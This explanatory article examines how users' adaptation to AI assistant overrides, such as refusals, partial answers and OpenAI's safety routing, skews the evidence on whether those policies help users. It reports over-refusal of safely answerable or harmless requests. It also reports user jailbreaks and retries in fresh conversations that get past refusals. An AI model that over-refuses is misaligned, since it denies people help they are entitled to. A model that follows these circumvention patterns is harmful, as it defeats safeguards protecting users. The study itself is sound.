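# How users' adaptation to AI overrides distorts the evidence on whether the overrides serve them

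## What is an override policy, and how does a developer judge whether it serves users?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT do not always do what their users ask. An assistant overrides a request when it refuses, redirects, delays or replaces what the user asked for. For example, it may answer only part of the request or pass the message to a different model. An override policy is the rule that determines which requests the assistant overrides and how. Developers adopt these policies for several reasons, one of which is to benefit the user.

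Whether users are better off under an override policy is a question of fact, which developers try to answer largely with data from people who use the assistant while the policy is in force. But people respond to overrides by dropping subjects, rewording their requests, trying again elsewhere or leaving, so the data comes from users whom the policy has already changed. User adaptation means any such change in what users ask, how they phrase it or whether they stay. It can make a harmful policy look good or a good one look bad.

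### Forms of override, and the reasons behind them

Refusal is the simplest form of override. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, OpenAI acknowledged feedback that the previous version sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely.

A partial answer gives some of what the user wanted and withholds the rest. OpenAI trains its models to do this. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the approach, called safe completion, in which the model gives as much help as the safety limits allow. Older training pushed models to either comply or refuse. The GPT‑5.3 announcement includes an example of a partial answer. A user wants trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The older model offers to explain the physics, with made-up numbers if the user likes, but declines to calculate anything that would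 help someone hit a real target. The newer model asks for the arrow's mass and speed and starts calculating.

Redirection sends the user elsewhere, such as to a crisis helpline or a friend. A model switch gives the user a complete answer, but from a more cautious model than the one they picked, so a developer who counts only refusals will miss it. Delay makes the user wait. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a digest of product changes, lists "temporary access pauses" in ChatGPT among the measures OpenAI released in November 2026 against online child sexual abuse. The assistant can also end the conversation, so the user has to start a new one.

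A paternalistic override is one whose stated reason is the good of the user who is overridden, not the protection of others. The form of an override doesn't show which purpose it has. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also switches models on its users. Its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that a narrow set of higher-risk requests goes to a less capable model or gets no answer, in order to limit misuse. That protects other people, as do the access pauses. A user's annoyance is no argument against a policy that exists to protect third parties. But if the policy is justified by the user's own good, the developer has to find out how that user fares.

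Real policies often mix the two. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" as a single goal, alongside protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI also says there that it wants to avoid being paternalistic, so it places as many instructions as it can at a level where users may set them aside. A later update shows why it is useful to separate the reasons, since a pooled figure would have hidden differences in the results. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one set of changes covering suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but reports the test results separately. Within long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by only 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations,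 on the model GPT‑5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

### OpenAI's safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a paternalistic override in the blog post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI said that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and would give people in distress more helpful responses.

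By the end of the month the system was running as a test, and users had noticed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT‑5 in mid-chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch was temporary and made message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that these topics covered much more than acute distress. It also reported one user's technical review, which found that the system often sent harmless emotional or personal prompts, and questions about the model's persona, to a stricter variant labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Other users got similar results. These reports establish that the system rerouted harmless messages, but not how often.

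Paying subscribers objected that they had chosen one model and were getting another, that they could not switch the routing off, and that they could not easily tell when they had been rerouted. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, quoted one who argued that adults deserve to choose the model that fits their own "risk tolerance" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, said that symbolic writing and artistic dialogue lost tone and intensity when the substitute replaced GPT‑4o. In November 2025 OpenAI staff invited questions on Reddit about a new model, GPT‑5.1, and within hours had more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. The Decoder found that many concerned the router, which users said had reacted to venting about work and to fictional violence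 in Dungeons & Dragons games. But many experts and users welcomed the safety features, according to TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (2025).

A developer can perhaps infer little from the anger about the people for whom OpenAI built the router. The Decoder noted that the OpenAI forum on Reddit consists mostly of engaged, technically skilled users, whereas most people who use ChatGPT never look at the model menu. Someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to be posting about product policy. OpenAI gave a figure that seems to support this in January 2026, when it announced the retirement of GPT‑4o, the model with the most vocal admirers. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported both this figure and the users' revolt in *Fortune*.

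The 0.1% figure, however, dates from about four months after the routing began, so it leaves out anyone who had stopped choosing GPT‑4o because the routing could override their choice. It is also comparable in size to the groups OpenAI wanted to help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The comparison is rough because these are weekly shares and the GPT‑4o figure is daily. The groups may also overlap, since some of the critics on Reddit described themselves as neurodivergent or under stress and had been using ChatGPT to get through the day.

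OpenAI changed the policy almost at once and has kept changing it. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records that on 3 October 2025 OpenAI released a version of its default model, GPT‑5 Instant, with new training for conversations about distress. The same month, OpenAI (2025) announced in a safety brochure that the router would now send sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT‑5 Instant, which replies faster, if the user had selected the automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. In December, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning models for people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Storyboard18, an Indian trade publication, concluded that the safeguard for sensitive chats was gone, and relayed OpenAI's position that the newer GPT‑5.2 Instant could handle them. That conclusion may go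 too far, since the October change had already made an Instant model the usual destination. For these users, the safeguard seems to have largely moved from the router into the default model, so there is no switch for them to notice.

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that in January 2026 OpenAI began to predict which accounts belong to minors and to apply stricter rules to them. An adult mistaken for a minor can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT in February and released GPT‑5.3 Instant, which refuses and moralises less, in March. An update in May made overrides more likely in rare, high-risk cases. ChatGPT can now draw on short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, so a message that looks innocent by itself may trigger an override because of something the user wrote before.

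### How a developer judges such a policy

The developer starts with offline tests before release, running the model on a fixed set of conversations and grading the replies. For the October 2025 update, OpenAI automatically graded replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, and had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 replies from the new model and its predecessors. It then estimated how replies had changed in live traffic. The first two columns of figures give the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's guidelines, and the other two give the fall in undesired replies.

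| Area | August model, offline | October model, offline | Fall against GPT‑4o, clinicians' ratings | Fall against August model, live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 50% | 97% | 42% | about 80% |

The gains are large, and the clinicians' ratings moved in the same direction as the automated scores, although pairs of clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. But every column measures how closely the assistant's replies match a description of good replies that OpenAI wrote with its advisers, not what happened to the user afterward. OpenAI also chose the offline conversations for their difficulty and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

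A more important limit of a fixed test set here is that the user in it cannot adapt. In The Indian Express article *ChatGPT for Teens promises safer AI*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews media for children, says a meaningful test has to use the product teenagers actually use, "not a model in isolation over an API". The article also describes a trial in which ChatGPT refused to write a pupil's essay but wrote it after repeated prompting, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have recorded a success.

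After the offline tests, the developer begins a staged rollout, releasing the policy to a growing share of users and checking the evidence before each expansion. According to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*, OpenAI presented its September 2025 routing as a way to learn from real-world use before a wider rollout. It matters who gets the policy first, because people who pay for an assistant probably differ from people who don't in what they ask and how much they ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that several releases went out by subscription plan. GPT‑6, for instance, reached the chat pages of paying users from 7 October 2026 and those of Free and Go users from the next day.

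A developer can avoid that problem with a holdout group, a random selection of users who are kept off the policy and compared with the rest. OpenAI reported no such group in its October 2025 account. It compared the new model's live traffic with that of the August version, but it had both retrained the model and begun the routing in the meantime, so the 65% and 80% don't measure the effect of the routing alone.

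Once the policy is live, the developer relies on monitoring data, which includes logs, ratings, complaints and incident counts. The logs show the override rate (the share of messages on which the policy acts) and retention (the share of users who come back). Ratings and complaints are supposed to show whether people find the overrides useful or insulting, and incident counts are supposed to show whether serious harm still occurs. Some of this data can also be used to train the system. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company continuously trains the general router, which chooses between fast and reasoning models, on signals that include when users switch models and which replies they prefer. OpenAI wrote this before the safety routing began, so it may not apply to that part of the router.

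The override rate is hard to interpret because the cases a paternalistic policy targets are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A hypothetical detector might catch 95 of those 100 and wrongly flag one in a thousand of all other messages. It would then flag about 1,000 messages by mistake, and about eleven of every twelve overrides would fall on people who showed no such signs. OpenAI acknowledges that its own measurements have to tolerate false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. The average rating of an override therefore mostly reflects the views of people who did not need it. A policy could get poor ratings while greatly helping the few people it was meant for, or good ratings while failing them.

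### The comparison that would settle it

To judge whether an override policy serves users, a developer has to know what would have happened to the same users over the same period without it, which is called the counterfactual. If $Y_1$ is how a person fares under the policy and $Y_0$ is how that person would have fared without it, the policy's effect on them is $Y_1 - Y_0$. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a woman who writes to ChatGPT about her divorce, for example, either has her messages rerouted that month or does not.

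Developers therefore estimate $Y_0$ from other people, or from the same people at another time. A random holdout group supplies $Y_0$ from users who, at least at the start, differ from the rest only by chance. A before-and-after comparison takes $Y_0$ from the weeks before release. Developers who have monitoring data but no comparison group also rely on the past, even if only through someone's idea of what was normal.

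Any comparison with the past rests on an assumption: that the users and requests the developer observes after the release are the same, in every respect that matters, as those before it. The complaint rate shows what is at stake. It is an average over the request mix, the distribution of topics and wordings that reach the assistant:

$$C = \sum_k p_k c_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of requests of type $k$, and $c_k$ is the rate of complaints about them. A policy can lower $C$ by improving replies, which lowers the $c_k$. It can also lower $C$ because people with a certain kind of problem stop mentioning it, which changes the $p_k$ and may help nobody. The developer can take a fall in $C$ as a sign of better replies only if the $p_k$ stay the same and the same sort of people make each type of request.

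In October 2025, OpenAI warned that its estimates of how many users show signs of distress could change materially, partly because users' behaviour changes. It published those estimates about a month after the routing began and based them on traffic from users who were already subject to it.

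## How do users change what they ask and how they phrase it?

After an override, some users resend the same request and others reword it. Some stop raising the topic, and others learn to phrase their requests in advance to avoid triggering an override. A developer can find resent requests in the logs fairly easily, and reworded ones with more effort. Requests phrased in advance to avoid an override are hard to tell apart from ordinary ones, and users who drop a topic leave no further requests about it in the logs.

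Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed people who use AI systems for mental health support. One man described a chat about how alcohol's effects change with age, in which he mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. The system replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor.

If the user had sent the same message again, the logs would contain two identical messages close together, though possibly in separate conversations. If he had instead cut the remark about himself and asked a general question about alcohol and age, only similarity and timing would connect the two messages in the logs. The developer would have to guess whether the second was another attempt at the first or a new question.

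If he had decided never to mention drinking to the system again, the logs would show the refusal followed by other subjects. They would show the same if he had taken the advice, phoned a doctor and had nothing more to ask. If he had instead started such chats by saying he didn't want medical advice, each would look like an ordinary request and answer. The developer would have the full text but no override to count, because that opening line had prevented one.

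### Resending and rewording among story writers

People who write fiction with chatbots revise their prompts a lot, so their logs are good for counting retries. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) uses data from WildChat, a public collection of about 4.8 million conversations. WildChat participants let researchers publish their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. Deshmukh and colleagues kept the English prompts of at least 20 words and used a language model to pick out the story requests. The resulting dataset, WildStories, contains 275,635 prompts.

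WildChat identifies people only by scrambled internet addresses, and people often open a new conversation to try something again. The researchers therefore linked prompts by their wording. They broke the first 300 tokens (words or parts of words) of each prompt into overlapping sequences of three, and measured how many of these sequences two prompts shared:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

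Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in the two prompts. The researchers put pairs with $J$ of at least 0.5 in the same cluster. Within each cluster, they attached every prompt to the most similar earlier one, producing 24,291 "edit trees", each starting from its earliest prompt. In 94.2% of cases the earlier prompt came from a different conversation, so anyone who studies one conversation at a time will miss most of these edits.

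An automatic tool detected refusals in about 23% of the replies to sensitive prompts (those with sexual, fetish or body-humour content) and 1.9% of the replies to others. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that came after a refusal repeated the earlier text within 120 minutes, compared with 8% of those that came after other replies. The comparison is within users, so the difference isn't merely due to stubborn people getting more refusals. People also resend prompts when nothing has gone wrong, perhaps to get a second version of a story. If they would have done so as often after a refusal, the refusals account for only about half of the resends that followed them.

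About 36% of the average user's resends were not refused. Among users who retried both in a new conversation and in the same one, 28% of resends in a new conversation succeeded, compared with 7% in the same one. This is probably because the earlier refusal stays in the model's input when the user continues the conversation, but users may also retry different kinds of requests in each case. A developer who counts by conversation will mistake a successful retry in a new conversation for two people, one who accepted a refusal and another who asked for something and got it.

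The 17% is a share of the prompts that people sent after a refusal, not of all refusals, so it leaves out anyone who closed the window and never came back. It also leaves out people who reworded the request, waited more than two hours, or tried another company's assistant. Deshmukh and colleagues also excluded follow-up requests from people who stayed in the conversation and argued. The share of refusals that lead to a retry could therefore be higher or lower than 17%.

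There is no comparable rate for rewording. The researchers classified 165,846 edits and found that about 15% changed a prompt's wording without changing the story, but they did not report how many of these followed a refusal. People who write stories reword things even when nothing has been refused. The same users built larger trees for explicit stories than for other stories, and the explicit trees were still 1.54 times as large when only trees without refusals were compared. So a developer who sees a reworded request can't assume that an override caused it.

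Deshmukh and colleagues also looked at jailbreaks, meaning text intended to get a model past its safeguards. They found that 83.1% of the first jailbreaks in a tree came at its start, and concluded that users typically adopt jailbreaking as a strategy up front rather than in reaction to a refusal. That share is high, since in a tree of three prompts, the median size, only a third of first jailbreaks would come at the start if they were equally likely to appear anywhere.

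But the method probably inflates the figure. A tree starts with its earliest prompt, and later prompts join it only if they share much of its wording. If a user heavily rewrote a request after a refusal, the new version would start a new tree, and any jailbreak in it would count as up-front. The labels are also imperfect, because the language model that assigned them had an average accuracy of about 72% across the kinds of prompt content it identified.

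Even a jailbreak that really came first may be a response to an earlier override, since someone who has met refusals while writing other stories has reason to expect another. Users may also learn from each other. The researchers often found near-identical prompts under different internet addresses, which could mean that people were sharing prompts. They thought it simpler to suppose that one person was using several networks, so they merged such addresses into a single "inferred user". If some of those addresses belonged to different people, the study would have counted copied prompts as resends.

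These rates may not carry over to paternalistic overrides. WildChat's participants used older models, from GPT‑3.5 Turbo to o1-mini. As Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge, the participants may also be more technically skilled than most users and more eager to hide disallowed prompts. Models that refuse to write erotic stories usually do so for reasons other than the user's own good. And a person in distress may be less willing to try again after a refusal than a person who wants a story.

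### Acting on beliefs about the system

Users reword a request to get a different answer now. They may also change their behaviour because of what they believe a system will do with it later, which researchers call strategization. For example, a user might not mention a bad week because she fears it will affect how the assistant treats her next month.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied this with music. In their model, a platform recommends a song $Z_t$ at step $t$, and the user responds with some behaviour $B_t$, such as liking the song or skipping it. The user gets a payoff $U(Z_t, B_t)$. A naive user does whatever pays best at that moment:

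$$B_t = \arg\max_{B} U(Z_t, B)$$

A strategic user instead chooses a way of responding to songs, $\pi$, that pays best over all $T$ steps:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right]$$

A strategic user considers how she thinks her present behaviour will affect later songs, so she may skip a song she enjoys because she expects the platform to play too many like it. The model predicts that naive users won't change their behaviour when they acquire a new belief about the algorithm or when they have more steps ahead of them. An experimenter can test both predictions.

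Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people, 657 of whom remained after exclusions for technical problems, failed attention checks and extreme values. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. At the start, half read that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half read that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to be told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, that it would give more weight to listening time, or nothing about how it worked. The player actually chose songs at random in both sessions, regardless of what participants did.

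The descriptions changed how often participants used likes and dislikes. Those who read that likes and dislikes counted used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read that listening time counted. Cen and colleagues give the ratio as 1.9, although the ratio of these averages is about 1.8. Compared with people who had no information, the first group gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes and the second gave 3.0 fewer. The promise of recommendations also changed behavior. People who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song.

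Since the player treated everyone alike, the differences between groups can only come from what participants believed. Participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, but that doesn't explain everything. The description that emphasised listening time didn't mention likes, yet people who read it gave fewer of them. People who expected recommendations also made about seven more clicks on average on the player's other controls, such as pause, though nobody had told them that those clicks mattered.

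The motive is less certain. If participants pressed "like" to get better recommendations, the descriptions should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. They suggest that people brought habits from platforms such as Spotify. The motive may not matter much for interpreting the data. One group gave nearly twice as many reactions as the other to the same songs, so a developer who took a reaction as a sign of taste would have been wrong about at least one group.

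After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in daily life. About 47% described doing so, but this figure is uncertain. It is the average of ten sessions in which ChatGPT sorted the written answers, and the standard deviation across sessions was 19 percentage points. Some people said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. Others kept several accounts or used private browsing for things they didn't want on their record.

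The experiment suggests that a developer can change users' requests just by changing what users believe about the override policy. An announcement, a news story or a friend's complaint might be enough, even for people who have never experienced an override. ChatGPT's safety summaries and age prediction also give users a reason to be careful what they write.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI assistants, and its direction may not either. A listener who guesses wrong about a music algorithm hears a few dull songs, but someone who writes about self-harm has much more at stake, and might say less to avoid a crisis message or say more to get help. Cen and colleagues also told participants what the algorithm responded to, whereas users of an assistant have to work out what sets off an override. The researchers say it is unclear whether their findings extend to higher-stakes settings.

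After the system pushed back, the man who had mentioned his drinking began to wonder how his information would be used later. He told Tang and colleagues that "you're not sure what they're gonna use the information for", and he felt that he had lost some privacy. The interview shows that an override can create the kind of belief that leads to strategization, but it doesn't show that he went on to hide anything.

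### What people did after refusals in mental health support

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal. Participation was voluntary and probably attracted people with something to say. The study therefore shows some of the ways users respond to refusals, but it can't show how common each one is.

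One user came to accept refusals. He said that when the system shut him down, he realised he was getting too worked up and started to feel better. Another later decided that it was only a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help him. A third moved from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which didn't go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance. None of the three reports having sent the request again, so in the logs of the company that refused, the calmer user, the discouraged one and the one who switched could look much the same.

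The interviews also suggest that the form of an override affects how well people can adapt to it. One woman who used ChatGPT for very personal conversations said she felt ashamed when a flat refusal implied that she had brought up something inappropriate. She still came to prefer flat refusals to gentle redirection, because they were easy to recognise and told her that something she had written was "tripping the system". It took her time to notice the standard phrases used in redirection, because they appeared in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation.

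If her experience is common, a plain refusal gives users better information about what to reword. That may help people with legitimate questions, but it also makes the policy easier to get around. A partial answer or a quiet redirection should produce fewer deliberate retries, since some users won't notice it. Those who do may not know which part of their message caused it, and might then avoid much more than the policy was meant to cover. Nobody in the study described doing this, so it remains a guess.

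### Hard-stop alerts in hospitals

Hospital software blocked some of its users' requests long before chatbots did. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard-stop alert as one that prevents an action altogether or allows it only with a third party's permission. Such alerts resemble chatbot refusals, except that they protect the patient rather than the clinician who receives them. Some let the clinician proceed after entering a reason. Clinicians may learn which reasons the software accepts and enter one whether or not it is true, so that the recorded reasons no longer show why people bypass the alert.

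*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial that allows a partial check. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that stopped clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Clinicians could get past the alert by phoning the pharmacist or entering that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to either this alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the danger.

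Clinicians used the pneumonia entry for only seven of the 194 alerts in the alert group. Even if all seven entries were false, they would explain less than 4% of what happened after alerts. The trial offers little support for the idea that clinicians learn which entry gets them past an alert and keep using it.

The clinicians do seem to have adapted in some other way. The researchers hoped that clinicians would not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes of an alert. This happened after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% of the occasions in the control group when an alert would have appeared. But the share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the alert's effect may have started to wear off. A three-month trial would have made the alert look more effective than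 it was.

The ten-minute measure would also count it as a desired response if a clinician gave up on a drug the patient really needed. Four patients in the alert group were treated late or not at all, including one who waited three days for the antibiotic and another who waited three days for warfarin. The researchers found no sign in the records that the delays had caused a specific infection or clot, but the ethics board ended the trial early. Before the trial began, the same board had asked whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the alert.

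Tajmir, Raja and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, looked directly for false entries in software used to order X-rays. They randomly assigned clinicians at an urgent care centre to order foot and ankle X-rays with or without software that asked about the injury. If the answers made a serious fracture unlikely under a standard set of rules, the software advised against the X-ray, and the clinician could cancel the order or go ahead. One of the researchers compared the entries with the doctors' notes for 158 visits to check whether clinicians were entering whatever got them through fastest.

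The entries contradicted the notes in 1.3% of these visits and agreed with them in 10.7%. In the remaining 88%, the notes were too incomplete to tell. Among the visits that the researcher could check, the entries contradicted the notes in about one in nine, but that is only about two visits out of nineteen, too few to support a firm conclusion.

The main result may also partly reflect better paperwork rather than better care, because the software made clinicians fill in the details that prove compliance. According to the records, clinicians with the software followed the rules in 92.6% of ankle cases, compared with 61.8% for clinicians without it. Yet they ordered ankle X-rays in more of their visits (64.3% compared with 48.9%), though this may be because their patients had about twice as many fractures.

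Studies of workarounds, the informal ways staff get past a system's rules, give more direct examples of misleading records. Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022), in *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, attribute them to mismatches between the workflow that designers build into a system and the one that staff prefer. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* describes eleven, including closing pop-up warnings without reading them. The researchers never observed this, but two nurses and three physicians mentioned it in interviews. One of the nurses said that the allergy warning appeared so often that she hardly noticed it any more, so a log entry showing that she closed it is not evidence that she considered it.

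*Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* mentions that some physicians order the wrong drug on purpose because they know the alert will then suggest the right one. The hospital's data would show a dangerous mistake prevented by an alert, even though the physician made no mistake and was using the alert as a search tool. A chatbot user could similarly overstate her distress to reach the more careful model. OpenAI would then record a sensitive conversation and a successful reroute.

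### Topics that users stop raising

None of these studies measures whether users avoid a topic after an AI override. Deshmukh and colleagues linked prompts by their wording, so the tree ends when someone drops a subject. Their first round of clustering left 68,271 prompts that matched no other. Some of these probably came from people who liked the story they got, and others from people who met a refusal and gave up, but the clustering can't separate them. In the music experiment, the player chose the songs, so users had nothing to avoid. Tang and colleagues asked about refusals that people remembered, but someone who has stopped mentioning a topic may not connect that with a refusal.

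The nearest thing to evidence comes from human therapy. One professional whom Tang and colleagues interviewed said that clients often feel she has broken their trust when they tell her of a plan for suicide and she has to bring in others. Their attitude, she said, is that they won't tell her anything now because they don't want her to call the police again. She said a therapist can sometimes repair the relationship because it rests on a human connection, but she doubted that an AI system could.

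Her clients keep coming to sessions, where she can notice what they no longer talk about, but ChatGPT's logs contain only what people choose to type. If OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, OpenAI could not tell from the logs alone whether fewer users were suicidal or a third of those who were had stopped telling ChatGPT.

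## Which users leave, and which stay?

Attrition is the loss of users from the data because they stop using a service or one of its features, and it happens at three levels. A woman who gets a refusal from ChatGPT can close the window and end the conversation. She can stop using it for one purpose, for example by taking her questions about medication to a search engine while still using ChatGPT for work emails. Or she can leave the service altogether.

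The log of an abandoned conversation ends with the assistant's reply, and a user who cancels their account produces no later logs. Leaving isn't bad in itself. If a man closes the chat to phone his sister because the assistant suggested it, the policy has had its intended effect.

The damage that attrition does to the evidence depends more on who leaves than on how many. Suppose $Y$ is some measure of how users fare, and a share $a$ of them leaves. The average among those who stay then differs from the average for everyone by

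$$\bar{Y}_{\text{stay}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{all}} = a\,(\bar{Y}_{\text{stay}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{leave}})$$

If the people who leave fare as well as the people who stay, the difference is zero even when half of all users go.

An override policy can drive away many of the people it is meant to help without noticeably changing overall retention. In a service with 100,000 users, 150 would show signs of suicidal planning at the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. If the policy drove away half of those 150 and nobody else, total attrition would be 0.075%, too little to notice on a retention chart. Everything the developer later learned about that group would come from the half who tolerated the policy.

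### The effect of a refusal on the next message

A developer could test whether refusals drive users away by answering a random sample of the requests it would normally refuse. But it would have to give answers it considers unsafe, and companies that build on another firm's model usually can't change what the model refuses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gets a similar comparison from existing chat logs.

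A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. The method relies on this variation. One prompt in the data was for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which the heroine hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. It appeared word for word in ten conversations with the same version of GPT‑4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. If only chance decided which conversations got an answer, the users who got one and the users who were refused are comparable, much as they would be in an experiment.

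Kireyev collected 354,127 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chats from a public site where visitors could try many models. The conversations cover 15 models, four of which appear in two pools of conversations, making 19 combinations of model and pool, or "cells". A language model judged whether the first reply in each conversation was a refusal. Kireyev then measured re-engagement, which means the user sent another message. The analysis included only prompts that scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, a low threshold that leaves out harmless prompts, which models rarely refuse.

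There are too few exact duplicates to rely on them alone, so the main estimate uses every conversation in this "risky" pool. It needs two predictions for a prompt with content $X$: the probability $\hat{e}(X)$ that the model refuses it, and the probability $\hat{m}_0(X)$ that the user continues if the model answers. With $n_T$ refused conversations, and $Y_i = 1$ if user $i$ sent another message and 0 otherwise, the estimated effect of a refusal is

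$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_T}\left[\sum_{\text{refused}} \big(Y_i - \hat{m}_0(X_i)\big) \;-\; \sum_{\text{answered}} \frac{\hat{e}(X_i)}{1-\hat{e}(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat{m}_0(X_i)\big)\right]$$

The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with a prediction of what they would have done after an answer. The second corrects these predictions using conversations in which the model did answer, and gives most weight to prompts the model was likely to refuse.

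In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, the predicted chance of the user continuing after an answer was 29%. The user did not continue, so the conversation adds −0.29 to the first sum. The user who got the episode didn't continue either, although the predicted chance was 37%. Because that prediction was too high, this conversation raises the estimate back up by about 0.37 before the division by $n_T$.

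Kireyev treated the estimates for 13 of the 19 cells as usable because those cells had enough refusals and enough overlap between refused and answered prompts. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a refusal changed the share of users who sent another message. The last column gives the 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

| Model | Conversations | Change after a refusal | 95% interval |
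|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT‑4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT‑4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT‑3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
| GPT‑4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
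| GPT‑4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT‑4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| GPT‑4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT‑4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT‑4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |

In seven of the 13 cells, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. There was no distinguishable effect in the other six, though a large one can't be ruled out in some of them. Kireyev tested for precision as if every conversation came from a different person, but many came from the same people. When the intervals are adjusted for this, the interval for GPT‑3.5 Turbo is 28 points wide.

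Simply comparing refused conversations with answered ones often gives a much larger gap than the adjusted estimate. For Koala-13b, the raw gap is 21 points, and adjustment reduces it to about 3. Models mostly refuse risky prompts, and people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue even when they get an answer, so the raw gap includes departures that the refusals didn't cause. The raw comparison can also err in the other direction. On risky traffic, people whom GPT‑4o-mini refused were about 2 points more likely to continue than people it answered, but the adjusted estimate is that refusal made people almost 5 points less likely to continue, with an interval that includes zero.

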